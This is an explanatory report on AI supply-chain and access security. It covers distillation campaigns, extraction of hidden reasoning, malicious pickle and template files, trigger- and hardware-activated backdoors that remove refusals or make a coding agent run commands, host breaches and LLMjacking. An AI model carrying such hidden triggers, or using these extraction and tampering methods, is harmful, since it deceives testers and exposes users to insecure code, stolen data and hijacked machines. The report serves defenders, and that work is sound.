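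OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal experiment that compared a student model trained on exact reasoning traces with one trained on what customers normally see, which is answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still thinks that hiding traces may limit the transfer of hacking ability. The advantage from exact traces looks less dependable than the effort spent on stealing them would suggest. However, both students had the teacher's answers, so the experiment does not measure how much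 the answers alone help.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies and gave much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from that report's totals.

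| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
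| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax set up an access service through a shell company. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already captured, rather than as new training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies and saved some of the exchanges for training. Some of these customers had included working passwords and internal documents in their requests, so their data reached a company they had not chosen to deal with.

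Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are good evidence of coordinated collection, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of them, and Anthropic competes with the accused firms and campaigns for limits on their access to chips.

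On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and StepFun, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies said that the campaigns began by late 2024 and targeted models from several American companies, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's list, but the two lists may rest partly on the same data because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

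OpenAI described a July campaign with far fewer requests. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, from Tom's Hardware, reports 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one group ran all of it and said the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

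The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. China's commerce ministry said the agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Chinese officials had earlier told their American counterparts that they would act if theft was proven, according to Mediafax.

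### How much ability the students gained

Even if all the alleged collection took place, the Chinese models may not owe most of their ability to it. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. People in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. It also reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors that a shortage of chips was holding China back. Distillation may save a developer much of the work of finding good training examples, but training the student model still requires chips.

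Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations looked for traces of copying in the models themselves. They gave open models 90 questions, each with the first few words of a closed model's reasoning, and compared what followed. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that on some prompts Kimi K3 continued in words strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the American open model Inkling nor a DeepSeek model resembled Claude in this way.

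The two negative results make it less likely that all models trained on public text sound alike. But the researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and it can't show how much any copied text improved Kimi. The negative result for DeepSeek, which Anthropic also accuses, could mean either that the tested model had not learned from Claude's reasoning or that the test can miss a model that had. A better test would train the same student with and without the collected exchanges, but for the disputed models only the accused companies could do that.

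Newer reports suggest the practice has continued. In October, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. Neither company immediately responded to questions, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Some in the American industry defend distillation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls it an important principle of open-source development and says restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

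### Hidden reasoning and the compaction flaw

A provider that hides a model's reasoning still needs it for the next step of a conversation. To avoid storing it, the provider sends the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by the same group that tested Kimi, showed that these copies worked across sessions, users and models from one provider. An attacker could therefore use a weaker model to reveal the reasoning of a stronger one. The attack worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers could no longer carry it out after the companies responded. The encryption was sound, but any model that could read the shared format was a possible way around it, so each model's reasoning was only as safe as the least protected model. Reasoning can also repeat passwords from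 a user's files, so a stolen copy can harm that user as well as the provider.

OpenAI's August fix stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to another model but did not cover compaction, an interface feature in which a model compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint hid reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol inside such an item and recovered it through two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Xint found the flaw in August and published it on 26 October, three days after OpenAI deployed a fix for it. OpenAI paid a $6,000 bounty and did not publicly describe that fix. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but it did not report training a model on what it recovered.

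OpenAI had acknowledged reports of compaction flaws by 30 September. If Xint's report was among them, the flaw it described stayed open for at least three more weeks. The GPT-6.2 models, released in November, have a broader defence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, they tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older, less protected models can no longer read that reasoning.

### Access without copying

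In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published a private key on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of which appeared to have been trained on internal SpaceX and Tesla data. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

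Anyone who found the key could have queried these models as an authorised user, but this would not have given them the weights. KrebsOnSecurity does not report that anyone misused the key. Cancelling a key ends this access but does not recover the answers a user has already saved, which after two months could be numerous and include any private data the models repeated. Egress limits and encrypted weights would not have helped, because the requests would have looked like normal use. A key that expired after a day and reached only one model would have exposed far less, though developers would have had to renew it and request more access as they worked.

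### What the controls achieve

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, work badly against anyone with many accounts. The July campaign against OpenAI averaged about four extraction attempts per user, and Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. A cap of 100 requests a day would have affected neither. It would have restricted Alibaba, whose accounts averaged more than 850 a day at the peak, but Alibaba could have kept up its volume with 30,000 accounts. Anthropic has seen one reseller run more than 20,000 at once. The cap would also restrict legitimate programmers, because a coding assistant can easily send over 100 requests in an afternoon.

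Linking accounts is more promising. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic tries to trace such groups to one organisation and ban them together, and demands proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious. Even so, when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Detection also has to avoid catching honest customers, since large businesses can produce some of the same signals as a distiller. If a provider has a million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones will flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. An identity check is tolerable for a wrongly flagged customer, but an automatic ban could stop their business.

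In October, Anthropic said that new measures had cut the data lost to distillation by about 90 to 99 per cent. This is the strongest result any company has claimed for its controls as a whole, but the figure can cover only the collection Anthropic detects. Some distillers may also have moved elsewhere. Anthropic's September report describes Zhipu giving up on Anthropic's best-protected model and turning to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Such a move would be a success for Anthropic but would do less to slow the distiller. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts on thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, which shows how much work enforcement takes but not how much data still gets out.

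The best measurements concern attempts to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested its safeguards against six attacking models that could adapt their methods. Their success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. These are large improvements, although OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a 0.2 per cent success rate would still yield almost 6,000 traces a day, unless the provider blocked the accounts first.

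Hiding reasoning prevents honest developers from inspecting the steps behind a wrong answer. The newer protections also interfere with editing conversations. If a developer edits an earlier message in a conversation with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic doesn't let new accounts make such edits with Fable 5.1. Software that trims old messages to save money may therefore need changes.

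A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's word choices. If the pattern survives training, it could help show that a student learned from a particular teacher, which the Kimi comparison could not do. It doesn't prevent copying, and the provider must keep it weak enough not to make the answers worse. A distiller can also rewrite the text before training. Translation, which the Shanghai researchers used for other reasons, would probably remove much of a pattern based on word choice.

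All these controls depend on the provider seeing the distiller's own requests. SenseTime allegedly avoided them by buying exchanges that other people had with Claude through outside applications and routing services. In such cases, the provider may see only ordinary customer requests, while an intermediary saves the answers and sells them.

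## Tampered model files and hidden backdoors

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can alter the files before other people download them. A tampered file may run the attacker's program on the computer that loads it. The weights may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Scanners can often find the program because the file has to contain its instructions, but they usually miss the backdoor because it consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned.

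### Files that run code when loaded

Saving a model means converting it into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation, and loading reverses the process. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can make the loading program call a function. This is convenient for saving complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker include a function that runs system commands. If a programmer at the furniture shop loads such a file, the attacker's commands run with the programmer's access, even before anyone uses the model.

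Python's documentation warns that loading a pickle file can run malicious code, as *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of model scanners, points out. PyTorch, which relies on pickle, offers a restricted mode meant to load only weights. Scanners examine the file before anyone loads it. ModelScan searches for unsafe calls, and Fickling translates the file's instructions back into readable code. A plain call to a system command is easy to find because the file has to name the function, but attackers can avoid the obvious names. *PickleBall* (2025) describes one model that used functions the scanners missed and another that reached forbidden functions indirectly.

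In the newest count, *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 recently created, popular Hugging Face repositories (9.3 per cent). Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 8,859 of these files.

| Scanner's label | Files | Share of labelled files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The 21 files labelled unsafe are not confirmed attacks, and any file that evaded the scanner would be among those labelled safe. The "caution" label may cause more trouble, because a company loses a third of the labelled files if it rejects every file marked this way and gains nothing from the label if it accepts them all. The count also leaves out obscure repositories, where an attacker may find it easier to post a file without close scrutiny.

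In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 753 developer posts about security from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that unsafe loading was among the most frequent complaints.

### What safetensors leaves open

The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so the file contains nothing to execute. But *PickleBall* tracked repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, where a program can still load it.

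Even if a weight file is safe, the code that runs when it is loaded may not be. A model with an unusual design may need its own Python code, which the user has to allow to run. The loading software may also have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes exploits for Keras and Skops, two libraries that save and load models. Each exploit opened a command shell on the user's computer.

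Most chat models also include a template, a short program that arranges the messages into a prompt. An altered template could add a hidden instruction whenever a message contains a chosen word, without any change to the weights. In GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers, the template sits in the same file as the weights. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, scanners rarely examine template logic, and poisoned GGUF files pass the checks on popular hubs. The source is weak, but the claim is plausible because adding a sentence to a prompt requires none of the dangerous functions that scanners search for.

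Some model file formats store the computational graph, the sequence of calculations that the model performs. *ShadowLogic* shows how an attacker can insert a calculation that switches off a model's refusals when a prompt begins with a trigger phrase. Adapters are small sets of additional weights that change how a base model behaves. They need no code, so an adapter in a safetensors file can pass every check for malicious code and still contain a backdoor.

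### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

To plant a backdoor in the weights, an attacker typically trains the model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary tests miss backdoored models because they behave normally under almost all conditions. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests. A tester who sends 10,000 typical prompts has a 1 per cent chance of hitting it, while a service that handles a million requests a day will hit it about once a day. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, even a million typical prompts are unlikely to reveal it.

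Planting a backdoor can be cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open model reliably write code that lets attackers run their own commands. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work took about an hour and cost under $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The number of examples needed probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so ten is not a general threshold. Paxton-Fear also controlled the fine-tuning, which is much easier than inserting ten examples into somebody else's training data.

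A scanner has little to search for in the weights, because no single number means "insert a flaw here". Cesarano and Monperrus contrast trained files with scripts and settings, which people can read to work out what they do. Very small networks may be an exception. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, discusses a paper in which GPT-6 Astra worked out from the raw numbers what small networks did. Those networks played simple games on a 10-by-10 grid, and critics dispute the paper's broader claims. Finding one hidden rule among billions of weights is much harder.

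The trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three language models that it had backdoored. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant reports that prompting did not work and that analysing the models' internals revealed the triggers in only some of them. A company that downloads a model has a harder task because, unlike the contestant, it does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Microsoft has identified three signs that a language model contains a backdoor, and wants a detector to recover triggers without any advance description of them.

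### Backdoors that respond to the machine

A backdoor's trigger can be the machine the model runs on rather than something in the prompt. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and different chips and programs round them or add them up in slightly different ways, so the same weights give very slightly different results on different machines. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained models to amplify these differences until the later layers could tell which machine they were running on. They then trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on Nvidia's A100 chip and secure code on its H200.

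Before this second stage of training, 11.8 per cent of the model's answers to a set of difficult coding tasks were insecure. Afterwards, 49.0 per cent were insecure on the A100 and 15.7 per cent on the H200. Scores on two general tests changed by less than two percentage points. An inspector who tested the model only on an H200 would have seen a small increase in insecure code and might have attributed it to chance.

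In November, the security company CertiK demonstrated a similar attack on an agent that can run commands. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the researchers connected an altered model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and sent it a greeting. Codex opened the calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on a remote server with an A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no code to check which device it was on.

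The attack exploits the way computers handle extremely small numbers. When CertiK doubled 4,096 such numbers on the Mac and the A100, the Mac always returned zero and the A100 always returned the correct result. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), CertiK trained part of the model so that its contribution depends on whether these numbers become zero.

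Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports another CertiK experiment, in which the model was altered to stop refusing requests on one of the machines. The original Qwen2.5-14B refused all 20 selected requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered version still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 replies on the A100 contained the usual refusal wording. With 18 further requests, 17 replies on the Mac and none on the A100 contained such wording.

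The contrast is too large to be chance, but the test searched automatically for typical refusal phrases, so it can't show that the model did what the requests asked. Both experiments also used small Qwen models on a particular pair of machines, although the calculator result held up when CertiK switched to two other inference programs. A real attacker would have to predict the victim's hardware and persuade the victim to install the altered model.

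CertiK advises companies to test a model on the machines where it will run, and to test it again after any change of hardware, driver or inference program. A company with several kinds of server would have to repeat the tests on each kind. CertiK also recommends limiting what agents may do. Codex could open the calculator only because it had permission to run commands, and restricting that permission helps against any trigger, including those that tests have missed.

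An attacker who controls chip manufacturing could split a backdoor between the model and the hardware. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack on image classifiers that alters at most three neurons and adds two small circuits to the chip. In the simplest version, the altered model misclassified every image containing the trigger when it ran on the malicious chip, but under 1 per cent of them when it ran without that chip. Very few attackers could carry out this attack, but a test of the model alone would show nothing wrong.

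### What derived models inherit

Most users of an open model run a modified version. They may fine-tune it, merge it with other models, or quantise it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whether a backdoor survives these changes depends on how the attacker built it.

BadBone, described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), is an attack on image models that works only after someone adapts them through prompt learning, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. In one test, the trigger succeeded 0.10 per cent of the time before adaptation, the same rate as with a clean model. In adapted models, it succeeded close to 99 per cent of the time on standard image tests. Two of six published defences classified all the tampered models as clean, and a third missed most of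 the smaller ones. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for.

| Attack | Change to the tampered model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BadBone | Prompt learning | The backdoor becomes active |
| HAMLOCK | Fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the weights) | The backdoor still works fully on the malicious chip |
| FloatDoor | Pruning 10 per cent of the weights, or calculating with higher precision | Success falls from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent |

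The FloatDoor result is encouraging because these changes hardly affected the model's abilities. However, Loose and colleagues tested only a version that inserts an invisible mark identifying the machine running the model, not the one that writes insecure code. They also warn that an attacker who expects such changes could train the backdoor to withstand them. HAMLOCK's durability is less relevant to ordinary downloads because half of the attack is in the chip. Loose and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that persisted through safety training.

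The rounding involved in quantisation can switch a backdoor on rather than damage it. Loose and colleagues cite earlier attacks that stay dormant until somebody quantises the model, fine-tunes it or compiles it (converts it into a faster form for a particular machine). The published file passes its tests, and a volunteer who converts it for home computers unknowingly releases the harmful version. Because repackaging groups such as lmstudio-community are popular, these attacks could reach many people.

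The effects of merging models are harder to predict. If a developer averages a tampered model with a clean version of the same model, half of each alteration remains, which may or may not be enough for the trigger to work. Each extra parent model also adds a supplier who might have tampered with it. Nguyen and colleagues found that fixes for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect.

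### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. If the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, the file is the one the developer meant to release. This fails if an intruder can replace the published hash as well. A digital signature is stronger because forging one requires the developer's secret key. Checking signatures blocks only files altered after signing, although AI CERTs claims it would block altered files entirely. The developer's signature also doesn't cover converted copies, because a quantised copy is a new file and needs a new signature from whoever made it.

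A provenance attestation goes further by recording who produced the file and how. For ordinary software with a reproducible build, outsiders can verify this record by repeating the process. The same source code and tools produce exactly the same file, so a different hash reveals tampering.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can verify trained weights by repeating the training and comparing hashes. The chips in a cluster finish their work in a slightly different order each time, which changes how the results are rounded, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs therefore produce different weights. Suppose an intruder in a developer's training cluster plants a backdoor. The developer's systems sign the resulting file and correctly record that it came from that cluster. An inspector who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different hash,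 but would have got one even without tampering. The signature authenticates the file but doesn't show that the training was free of tampering. SLSA and in-toto, two widely used attestation frameworks, only shift trust from the file to whoever signs the statement about it.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps separately. Preparing the data, saving the file and quantising the weights can give identical results every time, so outsiders can check them by hash, and only the training has to be taken on trust. This would help against a dishonest repackager, because anyone with the same software and settings could redo the conversion and compare the results. It wouldn't help if the original weights contained a backdoor that an honest conversion activated.

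One idea for verifying the training itself is to repeat the run and check whether the two models differ by more than chance would explain. But a good backdoor barely affects ordinary behaviour, so a tampered model might pass this check. Another idea is to use confidential computing during training. Its attestation would expose an altered training program, but not poisoned examples fed to an approved one. Neither method is yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

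An AI bill of materials lists the base models, datasets, adapters and software that went into a system. It can't reveal an unknown backdoor, but once somebody finds one, the list shows which other systems need attention. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Without such records, nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset. A bill of materials is only as complete as its suppliers' declarations. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, existing attestation frameworks also cannot represent models with several parents from different organisations, which include many merged models.

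All these checks apply to files, but an intruder may instead change the weights after a server has loaded them. Researchers at the security company Eclypsium did this in under a minute on an Nvidia platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker needs access to one of the small computers that manage the server, and certain protections must be off. Nvidia said strong memory protections block the attack.

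A customer who rents a model has no file to check. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. This would expose a provider that had swapped or altered the model, but not a backdoor that was in the model from the start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary serving. A provider could prove one reply in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, for roughly 7 per cent more computing. If the provider had secretly swapped the model for 1 per cent of a million replies, about ten of the thousand checks would fail, but a single altered reply to one chosen customer would almost certainly go undetected.

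## Hosting companies and model hubs shared by many customers

A customer who rents a model usually can't see the machines it runs on. The hosting company serves many customers, called tenants, from the same equipment, an arrangement known as multi-tenancy. Sharing saves money because an accelerator that one customer would leave idle most of the day can serve dozens. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that prevent one customer from accessing another's work.

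### What separates one customer from another

If the furniture shop and a bank both use the same open model, the inference program will often process their requests together in one batch. It then relies only on its own bookkeeping to send each answer to the right customer. The host needs a stronger barrier around a model or code that a customer uploads, because it is running a stranger's program. Many hosts use a container, where the program has its own files and network settings but shares the machine's operating system with its neighbours. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of, but it takes more memory. Some customers pay for whole machines for their own use.

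TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of their containers and moved through each service. They gained access to millions of private models, datasets and pieces of code. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, concluded that containers were not a secure enough barrier between customers, and said that hosts can easily misconfigure them.

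The three companies fixed the flaws that Wiz reported. Outsiders can't easily tell whether hosts in general have adopted stronger barriers since, but one host still had the old problem in August 2026. Lin, in *August 2026 security incident*, describes an attack on Zeabur, which hosts applications. The attacker exploited a flaw in one customer's online service, then reached the internal network of a shared cluster, the platform's accounts, its Amazon cloud account and its production environment. There the attacker read part of a database that held customers' keys and passwords. Lin acknowledges gaps in how Zeabur stored its internal credentials and limited their permissions. A stronger barrier around the customer's service or, failing that, credentials with narrower permissions might have stopped the attack.

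Isolation between customers does little to stop an intruder who logs in as staff, because engineers need some credentials that work across many accounts to repair jobs and investigate complaints. The leaked xAI key that KrebsOnSecurity described gave similarly broad access. A host may also rent its machines from a cloud company, whose security failures can expose them, and its developers may keep real customer data on test machines with fewer protections. Fireworks AI had problems with staff credentials, its cloud provider and test machines in a single month.

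### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks detected an intruder on 6 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the intruder had used internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a platform gives a program when it starts, and customers often keep passwords and keys in them. The variables the intruder read belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs.

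Inc. Russia reports that the second intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines, and that the attacker used it on 24 October to enter those machines and run unauthorised workloads. Fireworks noticed the same day, but the attacker had already obtained tens of thousands of files, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by UNN.

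TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes two accounts of the damage from Fireworks. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or traffic. It later reported access to account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, to secrets, datasets and "incomplete models". Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists some customers' model weights among the losses. "Incomplete" could mean that files were missing, which might make a copy useless, or that training had not finished, in which case the copy may well run.

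Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, reports that Uber received a warning on 9 October and established on 13 October that the hackers had accessed drivers' personal information. Fireworks published its fuller statement on 9 November, almost four weeks later. The revision mattered because a customer who relied on the first version would have replaced the exposed keys and assumed that its datasets were safe. It is wiser to assume that an intruder has read everything a stolen credential gave access to. Northflank, another host attacked that October, told its customers to assume this about all their environment variables.

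Early notices from Uber covered 7,870 people in three American states. Inc. Russia puts the total at nearly 150,000 drivers. The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks when it learned of the breach. When it wrote to Californian drivers, it had found no misuse of the data.

The attacker reached Notion's data through the development machines. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* explains that the attacker took transcripts from customers who had used Notion's Insights feature, including everything they had typed and the model's replies. Notion said on 12 November that the breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces and that it could not link much of the data to a particular customer. This makes the transcripts less useful to a thief, but also makes the people who wrote them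 harder to warn. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted the data it had stored there.

The damage spread furthest through the coding tool Cursor. On 30 October Cursor announced that its marketplace had distributed a malicious copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported this first statement without mentioning Fireworks. On 13 November Cursor explained that it had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies used to share data, and that the attacker had obtained the key from Fireworks.

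The key gave read-only access, but the storage area held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some contained working credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used these credentials to enter Cursor's business tools, then used a stolen internal credential to place the altered extension in the marketplace. The extension stayed there for about 11 hours on 29 October and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' computers. Cursor says an important step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

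TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of Cursor's customers. This small percentage offered little protection, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials. Each step in these intrusions has a control that would probably have stopped it.

| Step | Control | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A staff credential opened customers' accounts | Staff access to one account at a time, with a second person's approval | Slower support, and approvers may stop paying attention |
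| The cloud supplier's incident led to development machines | Encrypted disks and logins that the supplier can't issue | Little help if an intruder controls the running machine, unless it uses confidential computing |
| The development machines held customers' data | Artificial data for development | Some faults appear only with real data |
| Cursor's key opened the shared storage area | A key that expires quickly and works only from Fireworks's network | An intruder inside that network can still use it |
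| Old session records contained credentials | Removing credentials before storage, and deleting old records | Filters miss unusual formats, and deleted records can't train models |
| A stolen credential let the attacker replace an extension | Checking files against the original developer's signature | Every developer has to sign every release |

Deleting old records looks like the most worthwhile measure, because it needs no new technology and protects against thieves whatever route they take. Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, made it harder to create new credentials and improved its logging. Those changes mainly address the first row. The changes Cybernews lists do not include keeping customers' data off development machines.

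### LLMjacking

Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted to sell access to models. Security companies call this LLMjacking, the use of stolen keys or cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig named the practice in 2024 and estimated it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*.

Google and its incident-response business Mandiant now report larger losses, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Some companies lost more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before the attackers lost access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. Companies call Mandiant after serious incidents, so these cases are a poor guide to the typical loss.

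In one of the worst cases, a thief used a stolen key to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and ran up nearly $1 million in charges, or almost $2 per call. Wiz traced about 1.7 million successful calls to two other stolen keys. Those calls cost a little over $100,000 at list prices, or about 6 cents each. The bill evidently depends on which model the thief uses and how much text each call contains, so a spending limit protects a customer better than a limit on the number of calls.

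Wiz's two cases also show how much time a victim may have before a stolen key is heavily used. Somebody tested both keys with a single query within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began four days later for one key and seven days later for the other. A key that expired after a day would have stopped working by then. But many programs rely on permanent keys stored in environment variables because they are easy to set up, and thieves have been looking there. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. It found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame one group.

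The thieves often sell to specialists. Google describes services called LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models that would cost $100 to $250 through a comparable legitimate subscription. Google infers from the price that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, which is plausible, especially since one of its suppliers was the thief who ran up nearly $1 million. A low price alone is weaker evidence, because a service may have other sources of discounted access. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price and said it did so by pooling free credits for new cloud accounts.

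At those rates, $1 million of usage would bring a reseller only $50,000 to $150,000. The victim's loss can be many times the criminal's gain, so an estimate of how attractive a host is to thieves should use the resale value. Buyers also take a risk, because the operator of such a service can read every prompt they send.

Rate limits work better against stolen access than against distillation, where the attacker can open thousands of accounts. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed the traffic.

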